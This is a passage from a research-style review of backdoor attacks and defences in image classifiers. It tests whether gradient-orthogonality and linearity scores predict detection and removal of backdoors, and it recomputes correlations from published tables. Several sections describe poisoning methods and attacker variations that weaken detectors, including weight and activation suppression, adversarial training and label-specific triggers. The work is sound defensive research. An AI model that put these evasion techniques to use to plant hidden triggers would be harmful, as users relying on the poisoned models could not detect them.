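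| TinyImageNet, 40 classes | Input-aware | 0 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet, 40 classes | clean | 10 | 28 | 78 | 88 |

In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the detector finds WaNet more often than it finds Input-aware. The exceptions are the two versions of Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, the detector and data set where linearity had its best result above. The comparison is indirect, because the linearity scores come from different models, but it suggests that Input-aware is not an isolated case. It also shows that a detector that assumes less about the trigger can find WaNet easily.

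The results differ when the trigger works on only one source class. In that case, MMBD with the penalty finds 20% of WaNet backdoors and 48% of Input-aware ones on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rates (5% and 3%) are also different.

These repeated trials make the single verdicts in the 2024 study look less reliable. Neural Cleanse detected the Input-aware attack in 44% of trials on CIFAR-10, so a test on one trained model could easily produce either result. It detected the attack in only 10% of trials on GTSRB, where the 2024 study reports a clear detection. It also raised false alarms in 28% of clean trials on CIFAR-10, 38% on GTSRB and 90% on TinyImageNet.

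Yang and colleagues also measured how much triggered images overlap with clean images of the target class, which may be closer to what their detector relies on. They calculated the average cosine between the two at the network's last convolutional layer, using only the class's own features. This overlap was highest for Bpp (0.63), which rounds off colours, and for Input-aware (0.58). It was 0.32 for BadNets and 0.33 for WaNet. Across the eight attacks on CIFAR-10, those with more overlap tended to be detected less often by MMBD plus the penalty (rank correlation −0.59). The correlation is −0.96 without the clean-label attack, which had a low overlap but a detection rate of only 76%. These correlations are worth following up, but they rest on seven or eight attacks and weren't predicted in advance, so they don't establish that overlap predicts detection.

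One experiment is evidence against the scores predicting detection. Yang and colleagues tried to defeat their own detector with a trigger made from the target class's features. They blended random pieces of a dog's face into pictures that the network should label "dog". As they made the blend stronger, the overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.64, about the level between two clean dog pictures, but the detector still found at least 90% of these backdoors. It also found 98% of backdoors from an attack that Qi and colleagues designed to avoid separate clusters.

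Another of their attacks was more successful. The attacker uses the usual mislabelled images from one source class, but also adds the trigger to correctly labelled images of other classes, so the network learns to ignore the trigger on those classes. With a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, this reduced MMBD's detection rate from 68% to 20% without the penalty, but only from 100% to 94% with it. For a BadNets patch, the rate fell from 96% to 70% even with the penalty.

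### How much depends on the set-up

Detection rates can vary widely for the same type of trigger. UNICORN, a 2023 trigger inversion method, had a published detection rate of 95% for BadNets with 5% of the data poisoned, but Yang and colleagues measured 54% with 0.1% poisoned. The rate for BTI-DBF, from 2024, fell from 100% to 72%. Zhang and colleagues did not report linearity for any poisoning rate below 1%, so it is unknown whether the linearity score would fall too.

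Abad and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in a larger study of over 3,000 experiments, covering five attacks, four network designs and three data sets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K). They used the default settings from each defence's published code, so some defences may perform better with careful tuning.

In a test on ten poisoned models, three model detectors detected successful BadNets backdoors across network designs but missed Narcissus, a 2023 attack that leaves the labels correct. Detection was slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. Both scores and nearly all the results above come from ResNet-18 or similar designs, so there is some reason to expect worse results on other designs.

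In their results for Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-100, the average ASR left after the defence rose with the poisoning rate, from 41% with 0.5% of the data poisoned to 80% with 5% and 95% with 20%. Part of this rise may be because more poison makes the backdoor stronger. But each CIFAR-100 class makes up only 1% of the training set, so at 5% the target label has about five poisoned images for every clean one, and a method that discards outliers may throw away the clean images.

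Results also vary between runs of the same set-up. Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets experiment ten times on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and 0.5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the remaining ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences. They recommend that researchers repeat every evaluation and report the spread. Zhang and colleagues give one detection result and one pair of scores for each attack, so retraining the models could change some of the agreement between linearity and Neural Cleanse, and some of the exceptions.

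## Do the scores predict whether a backdoor can be removed?

The hypotheses about removal concern orthogonality, not linearity. Zhang and colleagues propose that pruning defences, such as Fine-pruning and ANP, and defences that make the network unlearn the trigger, such as NAD and SEAM, are highly effective against backdoors whose gradients are nearly orthogonal to the clean ones. Composite, which scores low on both measures, should evade most defences.

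### Separate neurons and perpendicular gradients

Both hypotheses assume that an orthogonal backdoor and the clean task use different neurons, so a defence can delete or retrain the backdoor's neurons and leave the rest intact. In Composite, both tasks use the same neurons, so removing the backdoor damages the clean task.

Perpendicular gradients don't guarantee that the clean and backdoor tasks use separate weights, although tasks that use separate weights do have perpendicular gradients. In a network with two weights, a clean gradient of (1, 1) and a backdoor gradient of (1, −1) have a dot product of 1 − 1 = 0, so the angle between them is 90°. Both tasks still depend on both weights, so deleting either one affects both tasks. If the gradients were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the orthogonality score would be the same, but a defender could delete the backdoor's weight without affecting the clean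 task.

The reasoning about neurons therefore gives a prediction only for low angles. An angle well below 90° means that the tasks share weights, so the backdoor should be hard to prune. A large angle can occur whether or not the tasks share weights. A high-angle backdoor that survives pruning thus contradicts the hypothesis as Zhang and colleagues word it, but not the reasoning behind it. The reasoning would be contradicted if pruning easily removed low-angle backdoors.

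### How can a defence remove what clean training leaves in place?

According to the persistence theorem, a backdoor with perpendicular gradients survives further training on clean images. Defences that fine-tune on clean images should then do worst against BadNets (79°) and best against Composite (43°), which is the opposite of what the hypotheses predict.

*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a defence based on the part of this argument about persistence. When a trigger covers the whole image, the defence briefly trains the model on clean images, on the grounds that such triggers overlap heavily with features of clean images. When a trigger is compact, the defence reconstructs it and trains the model to ignore it.

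The best defence of the hypotheses is that deleting neurons and deliberately forgetting are not ordinary clean training, so the theorem does not apply to them. How well this works depends on the method:

- ANP fits it best. Deleting a neuron is a large, abrupt change, whereas the theorem is about weights that move a little during training.
- Fine-pruning fits it halfway. The pruning can remove an orthogonal backdoor, but if it misses, the fine-tuning that follows should leave the backdoor in place.
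- NAD does not fit it. The teacher and the suspect model both learn from clean images, and Wu and colleagues class the method with those that fine-tune a model's weights, not with those that prune.
- SEAM fits it in practice, but not in the theory that Zhang and colleagues use.

SEAM first trains on clean images with random labels. In the linear approximation, each training step is a combination of the clean images' output gradients, and the labels only determine how much each gradient contributes. If a triggered image's gradient is perpendicular to all of them, no choice of labels can change the model's output for that image. SEAM can therefore remove a backdoor only because real angles are below 90° or because the weights move beyond the range where the approximation holds. Random labels help with both, since they create large errors that take large weight changes to correct.

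Orthogonality could help SEAM in its next stage, when it restores the clean task, because clean training that cannot weaken an orthogonal backdoor also cannot rebuild it. A backdoor that shares neurons with the clean task may return when that task is restored. The argument that a defence should work better at large angles is therefore clearest for SEAM among the four.

NAD's results are hard to reconcile with the persistence experiment in the same paper, where 100 epochs of clean training left the ASR of a BadNets model at 100%. NAD also trained only on clean images, yet it cut the ASR of a BadNets model to 0.9% and kept an accuracy of 93%. The two models had similar angles (73° and 79°), so something else presumably caused the difference, such as the learning rate or the attention loss. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for plain fine-tuning under NAD's settings, which would help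 identify the cause.

### What the four defences leave on CIFAR-10

The next table gives the ASR that remains after each defence, in percent, with the attacks sorted by angle.

| Attack | Orthogonality | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.79° | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| TrojanNN | 75.24° | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Dynamic | 73.83° | 0.4 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
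| Lira | 72.78° | 60.4 | 100.0 | 21.7 | 2.0 |
| Blend | 72.63° | 5.9 | 2.2 | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| SIG | 72.16° | 79.1 | 96.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Input-aware | 70.72° | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Invisible | 69.96° | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| WaNet | 65.44° | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| DFST | 64.47° | 0.1 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 4.0 |
| Instagram | 62.41° | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Reflection | 61.03° | 99.9 | 99.0 | 94.3 | 27.0 |
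| Composite | 42.95° | 91.3 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 52.4 |

The Reflection and Composite backdoors have the smallest angles and are hard for all four defences to remove. If the hypotheses are right, larger angles should also correspond to lower remaining ASRs across the other attacks, which would give a negative rank correlation.

The correlations below are again arithmetic on the published figures, not results from the paper. For SEAM, the calculation ranks the attacks by angle and by remaining ASR (1 is the smallest in both cases) and squares the differences:

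| Attack | Rank by angle | Rank by ASR left | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 1 | 13 | −12 | 144 |
| Reflection | 2 | 12 | −10 | 100 |
| Instagram | 3 | 9 | −6 | 36 |
| DFST | 4 | 11 | −7 | 49 |
| WaNet | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| Invisible | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Input-aware | 7 | 10 | −3 | 9 |
| SIG | 8 | 1 | 7 | 49 |
| Blend | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Lira | 10 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Dynamic | 11 | 4 | 7 | 49 |
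| TrojanNN | 12 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| BadNets | 13 | 3 | 10 | 100 |

The squares add up to 648. With $n = 13$ attacks and $d$ for the differences, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 648}{13\times 168} = 1-1.78 = -0.78 .$$

Two unrelated rankings would give a sum of about 364 and a correlation near zero. The same calculation for the other defences, and for linearity in place of the angle, gives:

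| Defence | Angle, 13 attacks | Angle, without Reflection and Composite | Linearity, 13 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | −0.17 | +0.37 | −0.22 |
| NAD | −0.26 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| ANP | −0.21 | +0.30 | +0.02 |
| SEAM | −0.78 | −0.64 | −0.34 |

Two unrelated rankings of 13 attacks would have a correlation stronger than about 0.56, in either direction, one time in 20. Only SEAM's correlation with the angle is stronger than that. For the other three defences, the weak negative correlation comes entirely from Reflection and Composite. Without those two, larger angles go with slightly worse results for Fine-pruning and ANP, though with 11 attacks this could easily be chance. Linearity predicts removal no better than the angle does.

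Even SEAM's correlation is of little use for predicting whether a defence will succeed. Among attacks with published angles, all but Reflection and Composite have ASRs between 0.1% and 4% after SEAM. A model with 90% accuracy and no backdoor would still label about 1% of frogs and trucks "airplane" if it spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, so the ranking of attacks within this range partly reflects ordinary mistakes. The clean-label patch attack still has an ASR of 23% after SEAM, but it has no published angle. If its angle is as large as those of other patch attacks, including it would weaken the correlation.

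### High angles that survive, low angles that don't

Lira and SIG are the clearest exceptions at the top of the table. Both have angles above 72°, yet Fine-pruning leaves Lira with an ASR of 60% and SIG with 79%, and NAD barely lowers the ASR of either. Blend's angle lies between theirs, but both defences reduce its ASR to 6% or less.

Instagram and DFST are exceptions in the other direction. With angles of 62° and 64°, they should share many weights with the clean task and resist pruning, but Fine-pruning reduces the ASR of both to below 1%, and NAD reduces it to below 5%. Reflection's angle is within 1.4° of Instagram's, but its ASR after Fine-pruning is 99.9%.

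The angle barely predicts removal. If a backdoor counts as removed when its remaining ASR is below 10%, Fine-pruning removes five of the seven backdoors with angles above 70° and four of the six with angles below. NAD removes the same number in each group.

Fine-pruning and NAD fail on the same four attacks (Lira, SIG, Reflection and Composite), while ANP and SEAM largely remove Lira and SIG. This partly fits the persistence argument, because Fine-pruning and NAD rely more on ordinary training with clean images. But BadNets, TrojanNN and Dynamic have even larger angles, and Fine-pruning and NAD both remove them.

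Another possible explanation is that Fine-pruning deletes neurons that contribute little on clean images, so it would miss a backdoor that runs through neurons in regular use, whatever the backdoor's angle. SIG's attacker adds the stripes to correctly labelled images of the target class, and Lira's attacker trains the noise generator together with the classifier. Either method might tie the trigger to ordinary features. This is a guess, since the study does not report which neurons Fine-pruning deleted.

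### The same defences on traffic signs

On GTSRB, the exceptions change places. The angles in the next table are still those from CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Orthogonality on CIFAR-10 | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.79° | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TrojanNN | 75.24° | 1.5 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| Dynamic | 73.83° | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Lira | 72.78° | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
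| Blend | 72.63° | 4.4 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 0.2 |
| SIG | 72.16° | 59.5 | 84.3 | 86.2 | 0.3 |
| Input-aware | 70.72° | 0.0 | 20.0 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Invisible | 69.96° | 0.0 | 1.1 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | 65.44° | 8.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| DFST | 64.47° | 64.9 | 77.8 | 69.4 | 0.3 |
| Instagram | 62.41° | 77.8 | 70.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reflection | 61.03° | 74.3 | 93.0 | 92.6 | 44.8 |
| Composite | 42.95° | 67.1 | 59.9 | 73.4 | 59.0 |

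Every defence now removes Lira, which NAD could not weaken at all on CIFAR-10. Instagram and DFST, which were easy to remove there, now keep at least 65% after Fine-pruning and 71% after NAD. ANP removes Instagram completely but leaves 69% of DFST and 86% of SIG, compared with 0.9% of SIG on CIFAR-10.

These results suit the hypotheses much better, at least for some defences:

| Defence | Angle, 13 attacks | Angle, without Reflection and Composite |
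|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | −0.74 | −0.60 |
| NAD | −0.62 | −0.48 |
| ANP | −0.41 | −0.09 |
| SEAM | −0.17 | +0.38 |

On GTSRB, the results of fine-pruning follow the angle closely, while those of SEAM, which relies on forgetting, do not. The pattern is reversed on CIFAR-10, so which removal method orthogonality appears to predict depends on the dataset.

Linearity performs about as well on GTSRB, with a correlation of −0.64 for both Fine-pruning and NAD. The six attacks with low linearity on CIFAR-10 are also the six that keep the highest ASR after Fine-pruning. This split is cleaner than the one for Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, where Input-aware was an exception. But no hypothesis predicted it, and it appeared only after a search through four defences, two data sets and two scores.

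All of this depends on scores from another data set. The networks may differ too, since Zhang and colleagues used both ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, and their table does not show which network produced which result. Lira may have a larger angle on GTSRB, and Instagram a smaller one. Measuring the angles of these 13 models would be a fair test of the hypotheses.

### The same defences in other hands

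Other teams have since rerun some of these defences on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, and their results sometimes differ more than the attacks do. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, a paper at the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, gave each defence 1% clean data. Eight of their attacks have a published angle. (Their reference for "Dynamic" is the Input-aware attack, so the table lists it under that name.)

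| Attack | Orthogonality | Fine-pruning, Zhang | Fine-pruning, Yang | NAD, Zhang | NAD, Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.79° | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| TrojanNN | 75.24° | 1.9 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Lira | 72.78° | 60.4 | 17.5 | 100.0 | 33.4 |
| Blend | 72.63° | 5.9 | 9.4 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| SIG | 72.16° | 79.1 | 8.2 | 96.5 | 11.2 |
| Input-aware | 70.72° | 1.5 | 69.6 | 1.2 | 21.6 |
| WaNet | 65.44° | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
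| DFST | 64.47° | 0.1 | 100.0 | 4.5 | 91.7 |

The two teams agree closely on BadNets, TrojanNN, Blend and WaNet, but get opposite results for SIG and DFST. In the 2024 study, SIG survives and DFST disappears, while in the 2026 reruns DFST survives and SIG mostly disappears. The reruns fit the hypotheses slightly better, with rank correlations of −0.38 for Fine-pruning and −0.45 for NAD, but with only eight attacks this is weak evidence.

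Some of the disagreement comes from how aggressively each team applied Fine-pruning. In one study, Fine-pruning cut SIG's ASR to 8%, but clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. In the 2024 study, clean accuracy fell only from 93% to 91%. This difference can't explain the DFST results, because the later team's Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 16 points and still left the ASR at 100%. That team also planted its backdoors in networks that had already learned to classify well.

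Results also vary between studies for Reflection, the standard example of a backdoor that no defence removes. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which gives defenders 5% of the clean training data, reports that ANP reduces the attack's ASR to 0.7%, compared with 94% in the 2024 study. Six of the eight existing defences it tests reduce the ASR to between 1% and 21%, and only two leave the backdoor largely intact, although Zhu and colleagues write that most defences perform poorly against this attack, which they call Refool.

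### A low success rate is not always removal

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether backdoors came back after a defence. They fine-tuned the defended model for a few epochs on data with a few poisoned images, which is called the retuning attack. A clean model resists this attack, so a sharp rise in ASR means the defence left part of the backdoor behind.

After ANP, retuning raised the ASR of BadNets from 0.6% to only 3.6%. Reflection had a similarly low ASR of 0.7% after ANP, but retuning raised it to 75%. SIG rose from 12% to 71% and Blend from 4% to 28%. Across the seven attacks with a published angle, the rank correlation between angle and ASR after retuning is negative, as the hypotheses predict, at −0.5. WaNet is an exception, with an angle of 65° and an ASR of only 7%.

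The Reflection backdoor returned even after Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on real triggered images with correct labels, which ordinary defenders don't have. Retuning raised Reflection's ASR from 3% to 71%, while BadNets stayed at 0%. The remaining ASR in the 2024 study may therefore hide differences between backdoors that orthogonality could help explain, but Zhang and colleagues ran no retuning test.

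### Unlearning along the backdoor's own gradient

Zhu and colleagues' account of removal also offers a way to resolve the conflict between persistence and removability. They treat the clean task, the backdoor and the removal as three tasks that a network learns in turn. Removal is complete if the final model gives the same outputs as a clean model on both ordinary and triggered images. They argue that, in the linear approximation, the removal task should oppose the backdoor task along the same direction in weight space and be orthogonal to the clean task.

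Ordinary clean training hardly moves the weights along an orthogonal backdoor's direction, so it is unlikely to remove the backdoor. Training aimed in that direction can easily erase the backdoor with little effect on the clean task, but the direction is hard to find without the trigger.

Their method, BI-BAU, creates substitutes for triggered images. It changes clean images slightly until the backdoored model gives them the target label, while keeping their original content. No clean model is available to check that the content is kept, so the method uses the model being repaired. It then trains that model to give the altered images their true labels, and repeats both steps. One version works without knowing the target label.

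Across eight attacks, that version reduced the average ASR from 99.6% to 1.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Zhu and colleagues expect a larger drop in accuracy for low-orthogonality attacks, which they say include SIG. SIG did have the largest drop, at 10.5 points, but the drops do not follow the angles published in the 2024 study. SIG's angle there is 72°, almost the same as Blend's, yet accuracy fell by only 2.7 points for Blend. For WaNet, which has an angle of 65°, it fell by only 0.7 points.

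*UPGP* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) first makes the model forget some normal samples and looks for training samples that this hardly affects, which tend to be the poisoned ones. It attributes the difference to the dot product between the gradients of normal and poisoned samples, which is the numerator of the cosine in the orthogonality score. To remove the backdoor, UPGP projects the unlearning gradient to make it orthogonal to the gradient of normal samples.

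If the average clean and backdoor gradients are at an angle $\alpha$, projecting out the clean component shortens a backdoor gradient of length 1 to $\sin\alpha$. The remaining length is 0.98 for BadNets, 0.87 for Reflection and 0.68 for Composite, so even for Composite, unlearning would be slower but not impossible. This estimate is optimistic because the projection protects only the average clean gradient, and protecting every clean image separately could remove much more of the backdoor gradient.

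UPGP reduced the average ASR by 96 percentage points across six attack scenarios and two network designs, and maintained performance on the main task. This supports using the gradient overlap to protect clean accuracy. The average does not show whether backdoors with smaller angles were harder to remove.

### Projecting the trigger out of the features

*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) tested whether a backdoor occupies its own part of the network, which a defender who knew the trigger could cut out. It used matched pairs of clean and triggered images to find the features that the trigger changes in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Projecting those features out without changing the weights worked mainly on BadNets. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 68% for WaNet, 89% for Blend and 94% for SIG. Blend has an angle of 73° and a linearity of 1.00, so both scores predict that it would separate as easily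 as BadNets.

Results from models that combine images and text are more favourable. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) found that a backdoor's effect on the weights of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, was separable from that of other tasks. When they knew the attack, they could erase the backdoor almost perfectly and keep 96% of clean accuracy on average. OrthoPurify (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*) brings the ASR close to zero by deleting the few directions in a model's weight update that lie more than 50° from those of harmless fine-tuning.

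### Logit-Margin Repulsion

The method that Yang, Xu and colleagues introduced alongside their reruns works on logits, the scores a network gives each label before converting them to probabilities. It is not designed to separate the backdoor from the clean task.

Suppose an ordinary frog scores 9 for "frog" and 3 for "airplane", and a sticker adds 8 to the "airplane" score. A frog with the sticker then scores 11 for "airplane", and the attack succeeds. If a defence lowers the "airplane" score for ordinary frogs to −1, the frog with the sticker scores only 7 and is still classified as a frog. The backdoor is intact, because the sticker still adds 8, but it is no longer strong enough to change the classification. This works as long as the defence also lowers the "airplane" score for frogs with stickers.

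The defence has three steps:

1. Find the target label. The method trains on a few clean images to make the network's answers worse, until accuracy is close to guessing. The label that the network then favours most is the suspect.
2. Widen the gap. For clean images of other classes, it penalises the network when the suspect label's score comes too close to the best of the rest.
3. Prune and repair. In the last layer, it deletes the inputs whose weights to the suspect label changed most during step 2, then briefly trains on clean images to restore accuracy.

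With $z_j$ for the score of label $j$ and $c$ for the suspect label, the penalty in step 2 is

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; z_c-\max_{j\ne c} z_j+m_1\Bigr),$$

where $m_1$ is the required gap, normally 3. If "airplane" scores 4 and the best other label scores 6, the penalty is 4 − 6 + 3 = 1.

One experiment is directly relevant to the persistence argument. Yang, Xu and colleagues chose a learning rate so low that ordinary training on clean images reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor only from 99% to 93%. When they added the penalty with a required gap of 10 and left images of the suspect class out of the ordinary loss, the ASR fell to 5%. Adding a third term, which protects the boundaries between the other classes, lowered it to 0.7%. Clean images can therefore disable an orthogonal backdoor if the loss acts on the right label.

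On CIFAR-10, the full method reduced the average ASR of nine attacks from 96.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy fell by half a percentage point. The final ASR was 0.7% for DFST (angle 64°) and 0.4% for BadNets (angle 79°). No attack's ASR remained above 1.2%, so the angle made no practical difference to removal. However, the nine attacks do not include Reflection or Composite. Zhu and colleagues also did not test Composite, the only attack whose angle is far below the rest.

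## What happens to the defences when the scores are changed

BadNets and SIG have different scores, but they also differ in trigger size, the labels on the poisoned images and the share of a class that the attacker has to alter. Any of these differences could explain why a defence stops one attack and misses the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the trigger the same, changed how the attacker trains the model, and measured the scores and the defences again.

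### Predictors and causes

A score predicts a defence's success if the two are correlated. It is a cause of that success if changing only the score would change the result. A correlation is enough to guess which backdoors a defence will miss, but building a better defence requires knowing the cause.

Varying one attack is a stronger test of cause than comparing different attacks, because fewer things change at once. But the change may still affect the defence without acting through the score. For example, Neural Cleanse may miss a larger trigger sticker because of its size alone. If enlarging the sticker also lowered linearity, linearity and detection would fall together even if neither affected the other.

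If only the score mattered for a given trigger and defence, two models with the same score would get the same result, however the attacker produced that score. If their results clearly differ, something else must also matter.

### Six ways to modify an attack

The study covers six variations:

- Poisoning rate: the attacker poisons 1%, 10% or 50% of the data.
- Low confidence: the attacker trains the network to be less certain of the target label when it sees the trigger.
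- Label-specific poisoning: the trigger works on one class only.
- Adversarial training: the attacker adds random noisy triggers to correctly labelled images, so that the network learns to respond only to the real trigger.
- Activation suppression: the attacker penalises the network when its activations differ from those of a clean model.
- Weight suppression: the attacker applies the same kind of penalty to the weights.

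Zhang and colleagues expected the last five variations to lower both scores and make the defences less effective. They trained 54 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, using three triggers (a patch, Blend and WaNet's warp) and three settings of each variation. They tested Neural Cleanse, ABS, Fine-pruning and NAD on each model.

The table shows the most extreme setting of each variation. For label-specific poisoning, it shows the pair of classes that the removal defences handled worst, where the trigger makes the model classify cats (class 3) as frogs (class 6). The last two columns give the ASR after removal, in percent. Bold marks an index above the detection threshold.

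| Trigger | Variation | Orthogonality | Linearity | Neural Cleanse | ABS | Fine-pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | none | 78.62° | 0.99 | **3.84** | **1.00** | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Patch | 50% poisoned | 80.16° | 0.96 | **3.95** | **1.00** | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Patch | low confidence | 66.42° | 0.99 | **3.81** | **1.00** | 13.8 | 17.8 |
| Patch | label-specific | 49.36° | 0.99 | **2.27** | **0.94** | 50.1 | 43.1 |
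| Patch | adversarial training | 71.94° | 0.94 | **2.98** | **1.00** | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| Patch | activation suppression | 65.59° | 0.84 | **2.33** | **1.00** | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Patch | weight suppression | 74.01° | 0.85 | **2.54** | **1.00** | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Blend | none | 78.64° | 0.97 | **2.34** | **0.99** | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Blend | 50% poisoned | 71.47° | 0.94 | **6.46** | **1.00** | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Blend | low confidence | 62.61° | 0.93 | **2.69** | **0.91** | 7.4 | 1.5 |
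| Blend | label-specific | 49.98° | 0.86 | **2.67** | **0.97** | 22.2 | 33.4 |
| Blend | adversarial training | 62.11° | 0.91 | 1.26 | 0.61 | 15.3 | 6.8 |
| Blend | activation suppression | 58.63° | 0.83 | 1.09 | 0.53 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Blend | weight suppression | 61.43° | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| WaNet | none | 73.76° | 0.94 | **3.12** | **0.99** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| WaNet | 50% poisoned | 63.54° | 0.93 | **2.84** | **0.96** | 2.1 | 0.9 |
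| WaNet | low confidence | 67.40° | 0.91 | **2.51** | **0.93** | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| WaNet | label-specific | 49.99° | 0.82 | 1.94 | **0.91** | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| WaNet | adversarial training | 59.51° | 0.82 | 1.16 | 0.27 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| WaNet | activation suppression | 55.79° | 0.84 | 1.65 | 0.55 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| WaNet | weight suppression | 54.19° | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Each trigger has two models with 10% poisoning and no other change, so the gap between them again gives a rough idea of chance variation. The remaining ASR differs by up to 3.7 percentage points, Neural Cleanse's index by up to 3.0, and ABS's index by up to 0.02.

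By this measure, the poisoning rate makes little difference to removal. Fine-pruning and NAD leave an ASR of less than 6% in all nine models, and both detectors flag all nine. The poisoning rate can matter much more for other defences. In CIFAR-100 results that Abad and colleagues averaged over attacks and network designs, raising it from 0.5% to 20% increased the ASR from 8% to 68% for Metasift, which filters the data before training. For NAD, the ASR fell from 32% to 25%.

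Zhang and colleagues write that five of the six variations defeat existing defences, but most of the effects on removal are modest. NAD leaves an ASR above 10% in eight of the 54 models, seven of them label-specific. Fine-pruning does so in 11, six of them from adversarial training. No model keeps more than about half of its ASR. Unmodified Reflection and Composite kept over 90% after both defences, so something other than the changes produced here must account for most of their resistance.

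### Low confidence changes the angle but not linearity

The patch trigger with low confidence is the clearest case, because only the orthogonality score changes. At the lowest setting, the network's confidence in the target label fell from 99% to 68%. The ASR was still 100%, since the target label only has to score higher than the others. Linearity stayed at 0.99 while the angle fell from 78.62° to 66.42°. Neural Cleanse's index hardly changed and ABS's did not change, but the ASR after NAD rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. This is the expected result if orthogonality determines how well removal works and linearity determines how well detection works.

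The result is more impressive because more of the backdoor survives at 68% confidence than at 99%, even though the defence has a smaller gap to close between the target label's logit and the others. If the other nine labels share the remaining probability equally, that gap is $\ln(0.99 \div 0.0011)$, or 6.8, at 99% confidence and only about 3 at 68%.

The middle setting fits less well. Confidence fell to 93% and the angle fell by less than 1°, to 77.85°, but the ASR after NAD rose to 8.7%. This was 43% of the total rise in ASR, although the angle had made only 6% of its total change. After fine-pruning, 46% of the rise in ASR likewise occurred by this setting. Lower confidence therefore seems to help the backdoor survive in some way that the angle does not measure.

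The other triggers also responded differently. Blend's angle fell by 16°, more than the patch's, but its ASR after NAD rose by only about one point, while its ASR after Fine-pruning rose by seven. WaNet's angle fell by 6°, and its remaining ASR changed by less than the chance variation between equivalent models.

Some of the fall in the angle may also come from how the score is calculated. In the usual classification loss, the error signal for the target label is the network's confidence minus 1. If the score uses the ordinary target label, this is −0.01 at 99% confidence and −0.32 at 68%. The second signal is 32 times as strong and pushes in the same direction for every triggered image. This makes the average gradient less noisy, so sampling error pushes the angle less towards 90°. The angle could therefore fall even if the backdoor used the same neurons as before. Measuring gradients of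 the network's output instead of its loss would avoid this problem, but the study does not report them.

### Weight suppression on Blend does the reverse

Two Blend models happen to have almost identical angles but very different linearity scores. One has 1% of its training set poisoned, and the other has the mildest weight suppression:

| Blend model | Orthogonality | Linearity | Neural Cleanse | ABS | Fine-pruning | NAD |
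|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% poisoned | 74.32° | 0.98 | 3.22 | 1.00 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Mild weight suppression | 74.33° | 0.80 | 1.87 | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Both detectors miss the second model, but both removal defences still work on it. Its linearity falls while its angle stays about the same, which makes it the counterpart of the low-confidence case.

This is not enough to show that linearity is the cause, because the same mild weight suppression makes WaNet's backdoor harder to detect without clearly changing either score. The suppressed model has a linearity of 0.93 and an angle of 67.07°, both within the range of the two equivalent unmodified WaNet models. Yet ABS's index drops from about 0.98 to 0.70, and Neural Cleanse's drops to 1.90, just below the threshold.

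Suppression probably acts on something that both linearity and detection depend on. If the penalty keeps every neuron close to its behaviour in a clean model, the backdoor may have to spread over many neurons, each with a weaker activation. ABS would then have no single neuron to find. Weaker activations are also closer to the bend in ReLU, which lowers the R². Linearity and detection would then both fall without one causing the other.

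The results for the patch trigger support this caution. Under the two kinds of suppression, patch models have linearity scores from 0.84 to 0.97 and WaNet models from 0.84 to 0.93. Neural Cleanse flags all six patch models but only one of the six WaNet models, whose index of 2.01 is barely above the threshold. It misses a WaNet model with a linearity of 0.93 even though it flags a patch model at 0.84. Neural Cleanse searches for small patches, and suppression does not change the trigger's size.

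### Eighteen versions of each trigger

Individual cases are easy to pick to suit an argument, so the rank correlations below use all the models together. There are 18 versions of each trigger. The correlations are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper. If the theory is right, angle should correlate negatively with ASR after removal, and linearity should correlate positively with the detection index.

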